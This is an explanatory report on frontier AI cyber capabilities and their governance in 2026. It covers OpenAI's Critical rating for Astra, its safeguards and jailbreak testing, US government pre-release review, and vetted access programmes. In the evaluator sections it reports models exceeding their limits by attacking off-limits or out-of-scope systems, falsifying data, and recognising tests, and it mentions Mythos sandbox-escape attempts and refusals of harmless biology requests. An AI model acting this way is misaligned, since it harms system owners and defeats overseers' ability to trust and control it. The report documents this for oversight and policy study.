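On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of these conditions:

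- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. Astra might have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. During the test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws.

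The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

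Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes complete attacks on two in its expert-led tests, so the rating was partly a judgement.

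Later evidence supports that judgement. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and started with some extra access because of a setup error.

Astra did not reach Critical in any other category. OpenAI rated it High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

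### The pause and the delay

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company had not yet found that Astra might be Critical. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and affected OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including Astra. Engineers used the time to isolate the training systems better and extend monitoring.

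After August 7, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. On August 18, a significant number of these jobs were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on August 28. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

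OpenAI also delayed Astra's release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It didn't disclose the original date, so it is hard to tell how much longer customers waited because of the Critical finding.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development, because it kept working on Astra under tighter controls. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying the missing safeguards as it went and held back any work that didn't yet have them. However, its published material describes the protections for Astra rather than a general Critical standard, so outsiders have little to check them against. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

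Rewriting the framework at that moment could make it easier for a company to pass its own test. But there was also a good reason to rewrite it, because it was written when OpenAI's models were much weaker and before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Building and attacking the safeguards

OpenAI prepared for the danger that a criminal might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, and for the danger that Astra might do something harmful that nobody had asked for. It trained the model to refuse more reliably and kept the classifiers and account checks it had used for GPT-5.6 to guard against criminals. It also worked on the model's training to address unrequested actions, and added a monitor that reviews Astra's reasoning and actions during a task. The monitor can pause or end the task if it detects something serious.

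To test the refusals, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because the prompts were written to beat its predecessors. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra can't simply have memorised the attacks.

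About one request in twelve still got past the model itself. That figure doesn't include the effect of the classifiers, which would catch some of those requests, so it doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

OpenAI then searched for new jailbreaks, mostly with automated attackers. One part of this work would have taken a single standard AI chip about 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. The company's own testers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help build attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The in-house testers had an advantage because they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside firms could see only which safeguard layer had blocked a request, which ordinary customers don't see.

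OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges.

The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation after reading an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The internal report contains details that could help attackers, so OpenAI published a summary in the system card, which it released with the model on September 3.

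### What the finding changed for each segment

The Critical rating had more effect on what customers could do with Astra than on whether they could have it.

| Segment | Security work with Astra at launch |
| --- | --- |
| A small group of testers | Advanced security work |
| Selected organisations in Daybreak | Early access, starting with the full standard safeguards |
| Businesses, paying subscribers and developers | Standard safeguards, which block most requests to build an attack |
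| Accounts OpenAI considers higher risk | A stricter version that also refuses most work useful to both attackers and defenders |
| Free users | Not included in the launch |

OpenAI planned to move more defenders after launch to Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for approved users. When OpenAI asked for a proof of concept, a small working attack that shows a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of arbitrary cyber requests under that setting.

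A subscription alone does little to help a defender test whether a flaw is real. Even in an approved organisation, each member has to turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, and anyone who doesn't gets the standard version.

As with GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work. With Astra, this could include long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking, so customers outside security may also face interruptions. In some products, such as ChatGPT and Codex, users can review what the monitor flagged and decide whether to continue. API conversations can't resume after the monitor stops them, so a business with its own software built on Astra needs a plan for tasks that end halfway through. Businesses can ask for automatic alerts so that their security teams at least know something has happened.

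SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar drawback in its own field. In its test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%. A biologist who sends dozens of requests a day would notice the difference.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking a nearby system that is off limits. The model Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while another model, Astra, never did. OpenAI cautioned that this doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary.

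The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It gave Astra hard security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500.

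The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. Together they show that Astra follows explicit limits much more reliably than limits it has to infer, which a customer couldn't learn from OpenAI's result alone. A business that gives Astra access to its systems should therefore write down what is off limits.

The institute was unsure how much weight to give its finding because Astra often suspected that the environment was fake. Astra may behave better when it thinks the consequences are real, but it may also behave worse or mistake a real system for a simulation.

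Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had the same problem. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed signs of knowing it was in a test in about half of the samples, and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

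Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often each model detected that it was being tested. The UK institute had too little time to complete some of the tests it wanted to run. OpenAI then published summaries of these evaluators' findings in its own system card. The card includes unflattering results and the evaluators' caveats, which makes it more credible, but OpenAI still controlled the document.

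Governments have their own testing agreements with developers, which can give them more leverage than a private evaluator has.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators longer and deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had access similar to Anthropic employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and can publish less freely.

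METR can publish what it finds, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more here than in most research because customers can't use a warning published after launch to decide whether to use the model on the first day. The agreements came too late for Astra's release, though they could give Apollo more than three days with the next model.

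METR had deeper access for its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it thought the main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it.

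A risk that is low for that reason may not stay low, because each new model is more capable than the one before. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

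Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see those examples and publish its criticism. Its policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

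The timing is still a weakness. Anthropic sends the report to the board and the trust only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. It shares the report with reviewers within a week of that, then asks for public comments within 30 days. Since Risk Reports also cover models that customers are already using, even a very critical review will often come too late to change who gets a model first. But it can affect how long customers keep the model and what Anthropic has to show before releasing the next one.

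## Government review before release

The US government tests new models before launch under voluntary agreements with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second process for models with advanced hacking skills, in which officials get the model first and then help choose which customers get it next. Neither process gives the government legal power to block a launch. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days because officials asked it to, and it is disputed how free the company was to refuse.

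### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

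According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a developer under these agreements gives CAISI a model before its public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The developer then decides what to change. CAISI can also test a model after its release.

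By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers were evidently willing to hand over unfinished products before anyone in government asked them to release a model in stages. NIST doesn't say how many evaluations led to a change in a model or a release date, so the total is weak evidence of how much difference the testing made.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails. A day earlier, the White House was reported to be considering going further and clearing new models before release.

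### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed it over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the original proposal gave the government 90 days to review a model. The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, gives the government up to 30 days.

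Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.

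The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

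| Step | Who gets the model | How long it lasts | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designation | Government testers | Not stated | The NSA director |
| Government access | The government | Up to 30 days | The developer, which can decline |
| Early access | Trusted partners | Not stated | The developer and the government together |
| Wider release | Everyone else the developer wants to serve | No limit | The developer |

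The order doesn't describe the last step, but "early access" implies that other customers get the model later. In the order's text, the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, so the partners' head start is added to the 30 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues read it the same way in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide from the law firm Skadden. News reports often say instead that the 30 days run until the public release. If a developer handed over a finished model on March 1, used the full 30 days, and then gave trusted partners two weeks, ordinary customers would get the model in mid-April.

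The order doesn't specify what happens if officials find a serious problem. It defines covered models only by their hacking skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that the government rejects as a trusted partner can't use it to sue.

The order's licensing clause states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Officials often cite it as proof that the process is voluntary, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline.

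### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved customers

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before the agencies had finished the framework. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the request said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

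On June 24 Sam Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited release the same day.

The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 organisations, which could use the models through the API and Codex. They could also use them through Amazon's Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). The models were not available in ChatGPT during the preview, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, so even people on the most expensive subscription had to wait. The limit applied to all three sizes, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI didn't name any of the organisations, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

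These 20 weren't the first outsiders to use GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes one software executive who had been testing it "for months". Another, Theo Browne of T3 Chat, wrote about having access and then losing it, but didn't say why. The limited preview may have removed some early testers as well as making new customers wait.

OpenAI wrote publicly on the day of the preview that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed to the limit because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

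In the same announcement, OpenAI also said it was releasing GPT-5.6 in phases because of the jump in the model's abilities and the uncertainty left by tests, which can't capture every way people might use a model. But Altman wrote on social media that the company had been planning an "open access launch" until the government's request. If so, OpenAI had already decided that the uncertainty didn't require a limited preview, and the request probably changed its plan.

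### Shared with the government, or approved by it?

The Information reported a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". But OpenAI described its first customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and then told officials who they were.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports an account from OpenAI that falls somewhere in between, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. It also reports that OpenAI expected to expand the list the following week.

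The memo is probably a better guide than the public statement to how the process worked. Altman was explaining to employees why most customers couldn't have the model, while the public statement had to avoid embarrassing an administration that described the process as voluntary. But Altman also had a reason to exaggerate the government's role, since doing so shifted the blame for an unpopular delay. Nobody has reported whether officials rejected any customers. If they did, and OpenAI then refused those customers access, the officials' "feedback" would have had the same effect as a veto.

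OpenAI and the White House also disagreed about whether the preview ended with government permission. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders.

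GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it in ChatGPT, Codex and the API and expected the rollout to take about 24 hours.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were. They could have been important fixes to the safeguards or small adjustments that let both sides say the review had achieved something. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the wider launch, so it might have made some of the improvements without the government.

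Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said that testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 preview was fairly quick. But neither side published the criteria for choosing customers or ending the preview, so the process wasn't easy to understand, and it is hard to tell whether it was fair.

### The framework nobody outside can read

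The agencies finished the framework in early August, about when the 60 days ran out. On August 4, White House staff went through it with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The government doesn't plan to publish it, and only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

What outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, brings together the main points:

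- The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and should do so when it is as close to ready for launch as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the government will run the review.
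- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed records of who uses it, with limits on access by employees.

When officials test a model that is nearly ready, they see something close to what customers will get. But the developer has less time to fix what they find, and a serious problem is more likely to delay the launch. A developer would be wise to leave time for both the review and any repairs after the 30 days.

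Under the limits on employees, a company under review could lose much of its own early use of the model for a month. But the break-in at Hugging Face is a good safety reason to control internal use. If the reports are right, these limits are one of the few parts of the process that deal with what a model might do before any customer has it.

"National-security risk" also sounds broader than the wording of the order, which mentions only cyber abilities. Officials may have meant the same thing by both, but a developer whose model is strong in biology and weak in hacking can't tell from public information whether to expect a review.

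Smaller developers that weren't at the meeting also complain that they don't know the rules. Many of them publish open-weight models, which the framework appears to leave out. That could help them by letting them release models without waiting for officials, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that want a review aren't sure whether they can submit an open-weight model.

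The exclusion also leaves a gap in the government's protection, because a review could have caught problems in an American open-weight model while its developer could still hold it back. Officials are worried about Chinese open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but a voluntary American review was never likely to delay those.

Nobody has said publicly whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests American models before release, and it is unclear whether the institute would have to wait until the US review was over.

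Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. The government has a reasonable case for keeping its benchmarks secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a known test, and the details might help attackers. The case for keeping definitions, deadlines or the way officials choose partners secret seems weaker. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither forbids nor requires publishing the rest.

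### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the commitments aren't limited to future systems that are smarter than people.

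The June order deals with individual models, while the Accord deals with how a company supervises itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

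| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

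Most of these deadlines are for starting work. A company can meet the second by signing a contract with an auditor, who then has no deadline to finish. The last is only an aim. None of the five requires a company to delay a model until an audit is complete, and none changes which customers get it first.

The auditors could still affect later releases. If an auditor found that a company's safeguards didn't meet the company's own standards, the board would have a written warning to consider before the next launch. The warning's usefulness will depend on whether the auditor can see unreleased models and, like METR at Anthropic, publish its conclusions.

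Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but isn't among the Accord's six signatories. The White House was considering turning the Accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it does, a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, only a public promise to the president.

### What the UK and the EU can ask for

The UK also relies on developers' cooperation, since they can refuse to give its AI Security Institute a model before release. Levi and colleagues consider the institute's role more established than the American framework, but the institute has no power to hold back a launch.

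Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models have binding duties and face significant penalties for breaching them. The Act doesn't require permission for each new model, however, so a company can launch once it believes it has met its duties.

Data protection authorities in both places may also expect a developer to consult them first if its own assessment shows a high remaining risk to individuals. This consultation has little to do with hacking, but it could delay a consumer launch in Europe after American officials have finished reviewing a model.

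Levi and colleagues called the US approach "comparatively light-touch", which fairly describes the text of the June order. The phrase fits the events of that summer less well, since the US government asked one company to limit a launch to about 20 customers and drove another company's models off the market.

### Does voluntary review work as a licence?

There are good reasons for someone outside the company to test a new model before its release. Developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models, because they earn money by releasing them. Government testers don't have that conflict, and the NSA presumably knows things about real attacks and targets that a company can't. If a model can break into hospitals or power stations, the people who would suffer have no say in the developer's decision to release it.

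Government review can also cause little disruption. GPT-5.6's preview was short, and OpenAI used the time to keep testing. Supporters argue that a short review done with the company is better than a reckless launch or a ban, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

Critics mostly accept that the risks are real but object that the government controls releases without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this argument in the most detail. It argues that export controls, a customer list shaped by officials, a reported approval and a secret framework together amount to a licence, although no single one does. It says that after what happened to Anthropic, every developer knows what might happen if it refuses.

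People with different politics have made similar criticisms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, complained that companies have to negotiate case by case because the rules aren't clear.

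Fear is a less certain explanation for OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic took its models offline. OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But by June 26 it had seen Anthropic lose two products, so it had much more to lose if it stopped cooperating, whatever its original reasons were.

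Levi and colleagues point out that the order sets no penalty for staying out of the framework, but that companies that do so may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. This might not matter to a small developer with no federal business, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would find it much harder to ignore.

The review is not legally a licence, so OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking the June order. But launching against the government's wishes would have risked an export order or something similar, so "voluntary" is a misleading description of OpenAI's choice. The process also lacks protections that a licensing system can give applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

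The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model and refusing the other, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But if the government and the developer both keep the list of partners secret, a rejected organisation may never find out that a rival got access.

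The think tank would keep government control, but it wants Congress to set clear requirements and give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Each restriction would be subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule it. This would give the government more formal power than the June order does, but that power would be easier to challenge, and developers would know in advance when the government could use it.

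Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead the oversight so that the public can see and question it. CAISI is already a civilian body and tested GPT-5.6, but the June order has the NSA director decide which models are covered. There is a case for having intelligence agencies run the secret tests and a civilian agency publish the rules, the time limits and, once a preview is over, the names of the organisations that got early access.

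## First access for vetted security and life-science organisations

Officials influenced who got GPT-5.6 first, but developers themselves run the programmes through which most security teams and laboratories get restricted models. A vetted access programme checks who an applicant is and what the work is for, then grants abilities that ordinary users do not get. To run one, a developer has to:

1. Invite organisations or take applications.
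2. Check each applicant's identity and purpose.
3. Set security conditions, such as stronger logins and limits on which staff may use the model.
4. Choose how much the customer may do with the model.
5. Monitor what the customer does.
6. Widen, narrow or withdraw access.

Anthropic started giving early access in April 2026 by inviting about 50 organisations. By December, freelance bug hunters with a passport and a paid Claude subscription could apply online, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

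### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, and its partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic chose these partners so that important defenders would have a head start. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

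Anthropic reported that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The slow part of the work was now confirming that each flaw was real, reporting it and getting a patch to users, which people still had to do.

Some of the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

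Anthropic was also running a smaller scheme called the Cyber Verification Program. Its first application form, *Cyber Use Case*, was for customers who believed filters were blocking legitimate work. Successful applicants got weaker safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, but they didn't get access to Mythos.

In August Anthropic began giving some customers the results of Mythos's work without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because an attacker can try to steer the model. Businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person had to approve each patch. Some risk remains, because an attacker could also use a list of unpatched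 flaws in widely used code.

Security teams could apply for Mythos itself from October 6, when Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic reported that it was better at finding flaws and tried less often to escape from its test environment (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). The drop in escape attempts matters particularly to vetted customers, who use the model with fewer safeguards.

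Two days after opening applications, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company announced free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. Both are for defenders for whom access alone wouldn't be enough, because they lack the time or staff to use a powerful model well.

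### One model in two versions

Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has sold one model under two names. It passes restricted requests from Fable users to an Opus model, while Mythos answers such requests from approved users.

Mythos still has safeguards for vetted organisations. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it lifted the cyber filters for security partners and planned to lift the biology filters, but not the cyber ones, for biologists. The Cyber Verification Program also lifts restrictions only for cyber work, so an approved security team still faces the ordinary restrictions when it asks about virology.

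Outside the restricted fields, customers lose little by using Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The gap was wider for the previous pair on a coding benchmark, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable's filters were on during the coding test and probably account for much of the difference.

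Anthropic can also change what separates the two versions without training a new model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company began allowing Fable in September to look for software flaws, but not to write attacks that exploit them. Partly as a result, people who code with Claude could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters. But Fable 5.1 still hands penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weak points) to an Opus model.

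When a biology request triggers the filters, a different model may answer it. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record when this happens, because otherwise they may not be able to reproduce their results.

The main weakness of the pairing is that everyone who uses Fable is using a model with Mythos's abilities, so a good enough jailbreak could give anyone with an account those abilities. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they use them widely.

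### Getting through Anthropic's checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, sets out the three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
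| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and both describe their security work. Defense Access requires only that information and some basic account security.

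Red Team applicants have to show that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can do this with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has evidence of recent work, such as a client reference.

Security conditions become stricter at each level. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, and customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15 they must also stop using long-lived keys and switch to phishing-resistant logins. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have these controls, but an attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection.

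Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products whose clients never see the model's raw answers. It doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's clients write their own prompts, because Anthropic would then be relying on the firm to vet them.

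Some activities remain banned at every level, including extortion, election interference and causing physical damage. Anthropic monitors approved accounts, and its staff review automated warnings by default, so the programme normally requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data. If Anthropic sees policy violations, it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, the top level. Organisations from Project Glasswing move into this level without new approval for the current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. New applicants must list the tasks they can't complete with Red Team Access. The early members have presumably shown that they can handle the model, but many joined to scan their own code and might not have qualified for Specialized Access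 if they had applied in October.

### One request at different levels

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. That month it also released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyber ability, as Fortune (2026) reported. By May the programme had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

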